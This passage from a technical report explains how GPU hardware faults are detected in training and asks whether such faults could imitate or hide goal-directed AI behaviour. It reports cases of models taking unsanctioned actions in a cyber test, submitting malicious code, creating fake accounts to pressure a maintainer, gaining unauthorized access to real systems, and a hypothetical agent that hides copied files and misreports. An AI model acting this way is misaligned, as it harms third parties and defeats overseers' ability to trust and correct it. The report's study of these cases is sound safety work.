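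During this replay, the software calculates a hash of the numbers that pass from one stage to the next. A hash is a short code derived from data, and identical data always give the same hash. If two corresponding groups have different hashes, one of them contains a fault. When it's unclear which is wrong, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare healthy machines. The replay takes fewer than 100 training steps, and the job can resume without the suspect group within an hour.

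To find the individual GPU, the system then replays the problematic step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one and compares all the intermediate results. The first difference shows which kernel went wrong and on which GPU. Engineers confirm the defect by running the vendor's diagnostic tools and, if these find nothing, by replaying the same workload many times.

Working in two steps limits the slowdown. Zheng and colleagues found that checking the results of every kernel made a job take nearly eight times as long, while computing hashes between stages slowed training by less than 4%. The detailed comparison therefore runs only on a few machines, after the main job has moved on.

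### Checksums for matrix multiplication

SDCHunter starts after something has visibly gone wrong, whereas AEGIS works during normal training. One of AEGIS's methods is a checksum for matrix multiplication, based on the identity

(AB)1 = A(B1)

*A* and *B* are tables of numbers, and "1" is a column of ones. Multiplying a table by this column sums each of its rows. The left side multiplies *A* by *B* and then sums each row of the product. The right side sums each row of *B* and then multiplies *A* by those sums, which takes far less work than the full multiplication.

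Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, so A(B1) is 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 for the top row and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93 for the bottom row. Now suppose a faulty GPU calculates 47 instead of 43 for one entry of the product:

| Row | Correct product | GPU's product | Sum of the GPU's row | A(B1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
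| Top | 19, 22 | 19, 22 | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Bottom | 43, 50 | 47, 50 | 97 | 93 | 4 |

The checksum shows that the bottom row is wrong, though not which entry. It would miss two errors in the same row that cancel out, such as one entry that is 4 too high and another that is 4 too low.

AEGIS uses a similar shortcut for attention. In the backward pass, the gradients of the values are

dV = PᵀdO

where *P* is the table of attention shares, *Pᵀ* is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and *dO* holds the gradients of the attention output. Because each row of *P* adds up to 1, the columns of *dV* must have the same totals as the columns of *dO*. An error in *P* usually breaks this equality, so one cheap comparison covers several earlier calculations as well.

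### How rounding hides errors

With whole numbers, as in the example, any difference between the checksums reveals an error, but in bfloat16, rounding alone produces differences. Between 64 and 128, the format can represent only multiples of 0.5, so each value may be off by up to 0.25. In a row of 4,096 such values, the rounding errors partly cancel, but the total would typically still be off by about 9. A threshold loose enough to avoid constant false alarms would therefore miss real faults, such as the error of 4 in the table.

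AEGIS avoids much of this by calculating the checksum earlier. Tensor cores add up products in 32-bit precision and round the result to bfloat16 only at the end, so AEGIS adds up the rows before that last rounding. Lei and colleagues tested this with artificial errors about as large as the normal rounding differences in the 32-bit checksums. The 32-bit method detected 98% of them. The bfloat16 method detected none, and found errors reliably only when they were about 10,000 times larger. In production, only the 32-bit checksums located real faults.

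Rounding can also produce a suspicious checksum, so AEGIS saves the inputs and outputs of the affected part, repeats the calculation when the GPU is idle, and compares the bits with the original result. If they match, the checksum difference probably came from rounding. If they don't, and the software is working properly, the hardware made an error. The repeat appears to run on the same GPU, so a defect that gave exactly the same wrong answer both times could pass this test. That may be a minor weakness, because none of the defects AEGIS found gave a wrong result every time.

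The system's other main method needs no threshold. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them for the backward pass. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two results, which should be identical. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents in the production records, partly because it covers more kinds of operation and partly because ByteDance ran the checksums on only a sample of calculations. With that sampling, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%.

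### Finding software bugs with OpGuard

OpGuard, also in use at ByteDance, applies bit-by-bit comparison to software. Engineers run the suspicious version of a training program and a reference version, such as an older release, from the same checkpoint. OpGuard records fingerprints of each major operation's inputs and outputs and finds the first place where the two runs differ.

Zhou and colleagues fix the random seeds, the order of the data, the kernels and the order in which GPUs combine results. They do not control the timing of parallel calculations inside custom kernels, because a correctly written kernel should give the same result whatever the timing. Any variation that remains is therefore a sign of a bug.

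One such bug looked much like a hardware fault. During a run on about 1,000 GPUs, an alarm reported unusual gradients after more than 3,000 steps, and engineers investigated for five days without progress. In a later run, the problem appeared around step 1,535. The cause was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two parallel operations finishes first. It changed a few numbers when certain rare combinations of tokens occurred. The faulty kernel had been part of PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, for seven years. Using OpGuard, the engineers found the bug in about 15 minutes.

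Errors that come and go at different steps don't prove that a chip is defective. The race condition could occur on any machine that ran the kernel, so moving the job to healthy hardware would not have fixed it.

OpGuard has also helped engineers trace an apparent software bug to faulty hardware. In one case, which closely resembles the crash over mismatched sizes described earlier, they had already spent 14 days looking for the cause. By finding the first difference, OpGuard traced the problem to an operation that had sent a token to the wrong expert because of one wrong bit. The engineers still had to test that operation repeatedly to confirm that the hardware was at fault.

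OpGuard located the faulty operation in all 20 production cases that Zhou and colleagues evaluated. The comparison makes training take about 25% to 45% longer in its usual setting and almost twice as long when it covers every operation. A lighter version that looks only for hardware faults adds about 1% to training time and found 21 faulty machines that had passed the vendor's checks.

### How many faults each method catches

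The published detection rates vary widely, mainly because the researchers tested different groups of faulty machines. In the table, "confirmed GPUs" are GPUs that ByteDance had already identified as defective.

| Method | Tested on | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss and gradients | confirmed GPUs (Zheng and colleagues) | 25% |
| Watching the loss | injected faults (Zheng and colleagues) | 16% |
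| Watching the gradients | injected faults (Zheng and colleagues) | 17% |
| Checking the optimizer's running averages | confirmed GPUs (Zheng and colleagues) | 50% |
| Vendor's diagnostic tests | confirmed GPUs (Zheng and colleagues) | 30% |
| Vendor's diagnostic tests | eight faulty machines (Lei and colleagues) | 2 of 8 |
| Vendor's diagnostic tests | faulty machines in production (Wan and colleagues) | about 70% |
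| AEGIS | the same eight machines (Lei and colleagues) | 8 of 8 |
| SDCHunter | confirmed GPUs (Zheng and colleagues) | 100% |
| SDCHunter | injected faults (Zheng and colleagues) | 91% |

Loss and gradients are poor indicators of hardware faults because training can tolerate many errors. They are also slow. Injected faults took an average of 127 steps to show up in the loss and 109 to show up in the gradients, compared with three for SDCHunter to detect them. A strange loss curve also doesn't show which GPU is faulty. The higher rate for real GPUs may be due to selection, since engineers found many of them because they had visibly disrupted training.

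The vendor's tests found 30% of the defective GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' study and 25% in another. The 30% was probably 12 of 40 GPUs, because all the percentages that Zheng and colleagues report for confirmed GPUs fit a sample of 40. The 25% was two of eight. With samples this small, the two results are practically the same.

The earlier figure of 70% is too different for chance to be a good explanation. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to their eight machines having already passed stress tests. The same bias probably affects the 30% figure, because most of ByteDance's defective GPUs had also passed burn-in. Wan and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 70%, but a sample with more obviously broken machines would produce a higher rate. Both figures can therefore be right, since the tests may catch most defective GPUs in a new shipment and still miss most of those that remain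 after screening.

SDCHunter's 100% detection rate has a similar limitation. To calculate the true rate, the engineers would have to know about every defective GPU in the cluster, including any that SDCHunter missed. Zheng and colleagues could measure it only against confirmed defects, 40 of which SDCHunter itself had found. The 91% for injected faults is more informative because the researchers knew where every fault was, although injected faults may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. For some of the 9% of faults it missed, the errors may have disappeared in later calculations before SDCHunter compared hashes.

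### What replay cannot settle

A clean replay doesn't prove that a GPU is healthy. If a GPU passes *n* independent replays without an error, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean replays therefore rule out error rates above about 0.3% at that confidence level. The mildest of ByteDance's defective GPUs had an error rate of one in 100 million replays. Engineers would need about 300 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing an error on it, which would take more than nine years at one replay per second.

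Engineers can detect a one-time bit flip on a healthy chip by saving the original result and comparing it with a replay, as AEGIS does. SDCHunter compares two new runs with each other, so it can find a fault only if the fault happens again. Even with a saved result, engineers can't tell from a mismatch that never recurs whether the cause was a cosmic ray, a rare defect or a software bug that depends on timing.

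An error that disappears under close measurement could come from either a hardware fault or a software bug. Such measurement made errors rarer on two of ByteDance's defective GPUs. When Zhou and colleagues used a tracing tool that made GPUs wait for one another, four of their 20 software bugs also stopped occurring.

A replay on fewer machines can also leave out the faulty one. A failure at ByteDance appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay didn't include the faulty machine. Engineers who didn't know this might have concluded that the hardware was fine.

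Above all, a replay requires records. For training, these include a checkpoint from before the error, the exact data, the random seeds, the software version, the order of communication, and a list of which machine did which part of the work. Zheng and colleagues advise operators to keep the workload that triggered an alarm for later replay. For a strange answer from a deployed model, an operator would need the full prompt, the settings and random choices used to pick tokens, the software version, and the identity of the machine. Without a deterministic mode, the operator would also need to know which other requests were in the batch. If these records are missing and a new attempt gives a normal answer, the strange answer could have come from a passing fault, a defective GPU, a software bug that has since been fixed, or chance.

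If an odd answer recurs on several healthy machines, a defect in the machine that first produced it is not the cause. A hardware fault could still have damaged the weights during training, and every copy of the model would then contain the same damage. Comparing the weights with the saved checkpoint would detect only changes made after the save. To find an earlier error, engineers would have to identify the relevant part of the training run and replay it, possibly months later and on thousands of GPUs.

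## Whether a fault could imitate or hide goal-directed behavior

A hardware fault probably couldn't give a model a plan, but it could trigger or strengthen a tendency the model had already learned. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because hardly anyone has tested whether faults produce behavior that looks purposeful.

### Direct tests

Only one published fault study appears to have measured this kind of behavior. Rubey and colleagues ran agents with random weight faults through Agentic Misalignment, a set of scenarios that test whether an AI agent would act as an insider threat. As described earlier, harmful actions became more common in one model and slightly less common in two others. A separate automatic classifier found a similar pattern. It judged behavior harmful in 38.9% of Qwen3.6's runs without faults and 46.7% with them, while the share fell for the other two models. With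 the run counts estimated earlier, chance alone would produce a difference as large as Qwen3.6's about a third of the time.

The test also provides little evidence about goals. Agentic Misalignment gives the agent a single turn, so the test can't show whether the agent would try another method after a failure. Each run had a different random fault. A goal-directed anomaly is consistent across situations, so a direct test would keep one fault in place and vary the situation. Rubey and colleagues did this once, with the fault that made Qwen3.6 more likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. The effect was much larger in tasks involving Slack than overall, and in any case the aim came from the hidden instructions, not the model.

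Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has no section on hardware faults, though its long chapter on misalignment has sections on known misalignment, pervasive unknown misalignment, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Whether a fault could imitate or hide goal-directed behavior therefore has to be inferred from fault experiments, defective machines, and studies of how much healthy models differ from one another.

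### Three tests for suspicious behavior

Investigators can check whether a behavior recurs on other hardware, whether it stays coherent over many steps, and whether it responds to changed incentives. How much each check proves depends on what they have observed:

| Observation | Recurs on other healthy machines | Coherent over many steps | Responds to changed incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strange transcript | Strong evidence of a learned tendency, but failure to recur proves little | Shows that learned abilities produced the steps, but not what started them | Testable only if the behavior recurs |
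| Behavior in many runs | Rules out a defect in one machine | Strong evidence against random errors alone | Strong evidence of a learned tendency |
| Lasting change from training | Expected whatever the cause | Possible whatever the cause | Possible whatever the cause |

If strange behavior recurs on the same machine, that doesn't show whether a hardware fault or a learned tendency caused it. Some of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested made errors whenever they repeated the same work. If an operator sends the same prompt to such a machine with greedy decoding, it may well fail at the same point. A learned tendency would also recur. Running the prompt on a healthy machine is a better test, because only a learned tendency should reappear there.

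A test that changes the incentives needs a control for the same reason. Suppose an agent deletes a log that could get it shut down, and investigators rewrite the scenario so that the log no longer matters. If the agent now leaves the log alone, that suggests the deletion served a purpose, but the new wording could also have stopped a hardware error. It changes the numbers inside the model, and some defects cause errors only when those numbers fall within certain ranges. Investigators should therefore also reword the scenario several times without changing the incentive. A purposeful behavior should continue when only the wording changes and stop when the incentive is removed. A hardware error might stop in either case, but there is no reason to expect it to depend on what the text means.

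### A single strange transcript

Suppose an agent copies files it was not supposed to touch, conceals the copies and then reports that nothing unusual happened. Random errors alone are very unlikely to produce such a transcript, because each step has to fit the ones before it. If the plan involved ten decisions, and a random error had a one-in-ten chance of producing a suitable one each time, the chance of getting all ten would be one in 10 billion.

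More plausibly, a single fault could change one word early in an agent's reasoning, and the model would continue from that word with every later calculation correct. The transcript would be coherent because the model's learned abilities produced nearly all of it.

Even a fault that lasts the whole run can leave those abilities mostly intact. Some of Rubey and colleagues' agents corrected failed commands despite a corrupted weight, so an agent that works around an obstacle could still be running on faulty hardware.

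Most deployed models pick their words partly at random, so if one changed word is enough to send a model toward a harmful aim, chance could do it without a fault. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Instability of Safety* (2025) as finding that changes in the sampling seed and temperature flipped a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts, on average. Chance is therefore a much more common reason than a fault for a model to refuse a request once and comply the next time.

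Investigators could cut the transcript off just after the first odd word and have the model continue it many times on healthy hardware. If the model often heads for the same outcome, it has that tendency, regardless of what caused the odd word. They could then cut the transcript just before the odd word to see how often the model heads for that outcome without it.

### Behavior that recurs across many runs

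The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, encountered a case of this kind in July 2026 while testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

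Hardware faults are a very poor explanation for the unsanctioned actions AISI found, because they are too rare. At AISI's rate, 1,000 runs would include about 209 with unsanctioned actions. If faults changed the outcome of one run in 10,000, and every changed run looked like deliberate misbehavior, faults could explain only 0.1 runs on average. Both assumptions are generous, since the earlier illustration for passing faults gave one silently altered answer in 90 million, and most visible effects of faults are crashes, gibberish or ordinary mistakes.

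More generally, if faults change a share *q* of all runs, and a share *r* of all runs shows the behavior, then

largest share of cases that faults can explain = q / r

Here the ratio is 0.0001 / 0.209, or about 0.05%. With only 43 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, but this hardly matters because 0.209 is about 2,000 times as large as 0.0001.

Hardware would remain a poor explanation even if every run on a copy of the model with a defective GPU went wrong in exactly this way. By the rough estimate given earlier, about 0.8% of copies might include a defective GPU. If each run used one copy, the result would be 8 cases in 1,000 instead of 209. This calculation would fail if many of the 43 runs had used the same defective machine, so investigators should check which machines were involved.

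The other tests support the same conclusion. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. They have different weights and normally run on different machines, so a defect in one machine cannot explain the pattern.

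The model was pursuing a task that the evaluators had set, so the incident is not clear evidence that the model had an aim of its own. But similar conduct, with similar excuses, appeared across many runs and settings, and random faults would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

### One event among billions of answers

The limit q/r is useful only if the behavior is more common than faults. The table keeps the assumption that faults change one run in 10,000, or 100,000 runs in a billion:

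| Runs that show the behavior | Cases per billion runs | Largest share that faults could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 210 million | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, faults could account for the single case if only one of the 100,000 changed runs looked purposeful. Faults occasionally produce fluent, valid actions that are wrong, so comparing magnitudes can no longer rule them out.

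That doesn't make a fault the likely explanation, because any of the other 999.9 million runs, which had no such fault, could have produced a rare transcript through the normal random choice of words. A fault becomes the better explanation only if a run changed by a fault is more than about 10,000 times as likely as a normal one to produce such a transcript. The ratio could well be that high for a page of gibberish. A ratio that high seems much less plausible for a coherent plan, although nobody has measured it.

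Companies already search for rare events on this scale. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, or about one per 120 million transcripts. (It found no others of similar or worse severity.)

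At that rate, we cannot rule out hardware faults from the numbers alone. All four incidents came from the same partner's tests, which had accidentally allowed internet access. Random faults would not favor one partner's tests, but this pattern is weaker evidence against faults than it seems, because a model could reach a real system only if it had internet access. Repetition is better evidence, and The Next Web reported that one of the models attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

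### A lasting change acquired in training

A behavior caused by a fault during training recurs on healthy machines, because every copy of the model has the same weights. The behavior may also be coherent and respond to incentives, because the model still learns from training after the fault. Whether a fault can explain such behavior therefore depends on whether it can change what a model learns.

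Training on most of the faulty nodes described earlier changed a model's answers about as much as a new random seed would. That change may still matter, because two models with the same test score can behave differently in unusual situations.

Chang and colleagues measured such differences in refusals. They started with 75 language models of about 1 billion weights each, trained on 25 datasets with three random seeds per dataset. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They tested these on 3,212 prompts designed to get around safety training and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. Two models with exactly the same pattern of failures would have a correlation of 1.

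| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same initial training run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but a different seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Which prompts a model failed to refuse therefore depended much more on the particular training run than on the data. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in how often a model failed overall, the training run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%.

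The experiment most relevant to hardware repeated one training run twice with the same seed. The new runs had the same initial weights and data order as the original, so only hardware, software and effects such as rounding could make them differ from it. The resulting models had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run. Even the two repeats, which used the same hardware and software, had a correlation of only 0.851 with each other. Tiny numerical differences were enough to change refusals almost as much as a new seed did. Chang and colleagues didn't inject any faults, but a small hardware error early in training would probably have a similar effect.

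The timing of the fault matters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny disturbances reliably made identical training runs diverge during an early, chaotic phase, and that this sensitivity fell rapidly as training continued. Model size may matter too. According to Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds become more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. Chang and colleagues' results may therefore overstate the variation in the largest models, although models that agree on ordinary text may still differ in what they refuse.

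The seed also affects the results of fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset. In the most extreme case, one model's score on a harmfulness test was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning substantially raised harmfulness in every case, so the seed changed only the size of the increase.

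### Seeds and emergent misalignment

A more dramatic example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code completed it with "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening and shooting the person.

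Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on both kinds of code with two random seeds. They scored alignment from 0 to 10 and measured how much lower the score was after insecure code than after secure code. These are the models with a statistically significant difference for at least one seed:

| Model | Difference, one seed | Difference, other seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
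| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Three models therefore met the study's test for emergent misalignment with one seed and failed it with the other. But all five models moved in the same direction with both seeds, and some of the difference in how far they moved is probably measurement noise, so the table doesn't quite show that the seed decided whether these three became misaligned. The seed also affected timing. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other.

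*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), by contrast, suggests that the starting model and the data determine much of the outcome, leaving less to chance. The researchers varied the learning schedule to push one narrow fine-tuning task toward different solutions. They found no strong runs that were better aligned overall while fitting the training data equally well. They could also predict detailed alignment scores from the model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning.

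In these experiments, the training data encouraged bad behavior and the seed affected how far it went. None of them shows a new seed creating a broad harmful aim from ordinary data. A fault that acts like a new seed could therefore strengthen or weaken a tendency that the data already encourage, but it is unlikely to create a new one. It also adds little to the existing risk, because rounding already makes each training run turn out differently, and developers test whichever model results. A fault is more worrying if it damages the model more than a new seed would, or if it changes the weights after the safety tests.

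Proving that a fault caused a learned behavior would take a lot of computing. Engineers could go back to a checkpoint from before the fault and repeat the training without it. If the behavior disappeared, that wouldn't prove the fault had caused it, because any other tiny change might have removed it too. They would also need several runs with harmless changes for comparison. Chang and colleagues cite a study that trained ten models with 7 billion weights each, using about 15,000 GPU-hours per model, and the largest models need far more.

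### Noise in measured rates

Faults could also make a real pattern harder to see, although random faults add very little noise in a well-designed evaluation. If a model misbehaves in 3% of cases, the rate measured over 1,000 runs will typically be off by about 0.5 percentage points by chance. Faults that change one run in 10,000 would shift the expected rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

The problem is larger if the whole evaluation runs on one defective machine, because the same fault can affect every run and adding more runs doesn't average out the error. The one fault that Rubey and colleagues tested across a whole benchmark raised the success rate of attacks from 31% to 43%, and another fault might lower a rate by as much. Evaluators need about 250 runs on each of two machines to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. They can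 reduce the risk by spreading their runs over several machines and recording which machine each run used.

Gibberish can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in a third of its normal runs, and faults turn 11% of all runs into gibberish. If the evaluation counts gibberish as harmless, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 33% to about 30%. In their test of hidden instructions, Rubey and colleagues avoided this by comparing only pairs of runs in which the agent had completed its normal task both with and without the fault.

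### Discarded runs

Evaluators often leave out runs that crash or produce nonsense, which is reasonable but can hide cases of harmful behavior. Suppose they discard 50 of 1,000 runs and find 30 harmful ones among the remaining 950, a rate of 3.2%. The rate for all 1,000 would be 3.0% if none of the discarded runs would have been harmful, and 8.0% if all of them would have been. The lower figure is usually closer to the truth, unless the harmful behavior itself makes a run more likely to fail. Publishing the number of discarded runs lets readers calculate both limits.

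An incomplete set of records can hide a real case, as happened in Anthropic's search for security incidents. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. While preparing records for METR, an independent evaluation group, Anthropic noticed that the scan had left out a set of transcripts that also turned out to have internet access, and it found a fourth incident among them.

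Something similar can happen in training when engineers return to an earlier checkpoint after a loss spike. They discard the model from the affected steps, and unless they keep a copy, nobody can later find out whether it behaved strangely or why.

### Real patterns dismissed as glitches

The more serious risk is probably that people accept a hardware explanation too easily. An evaluator might see a strange transcript, fail to reproduce it and record it as a glitch. Each decision could seem sensible even when the transcripts, read together, repeatedly show the same aim. Defects on different chips affect different circuits and calculations, so similar behavior on several machines points to something they share, such as the weights, the software or the prompts.

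Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model first reasons that it is in a simulation. It makes sense to be just as cautious about discounting behavior because of a possible hardware fault that no one has confirmed. If no machine fails a test and no replay gives different bits, the accurate label is "unexplained", and evaluators should keep the transcript to compare with later ones.

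Wrongly blaming a chip for a model's goal-directed behavior leaves the tendency in every copy of the model, whereas mistaking a chip's errors for purposeful behavior mainly wastes investigators' time. Replacing the chip may even seem to solve the problem, because a model that misbehaves in one run out of 1,000 has a 61% chance of getting through the next 500 runs cleanly, with or without new hardware. An operator would need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000.
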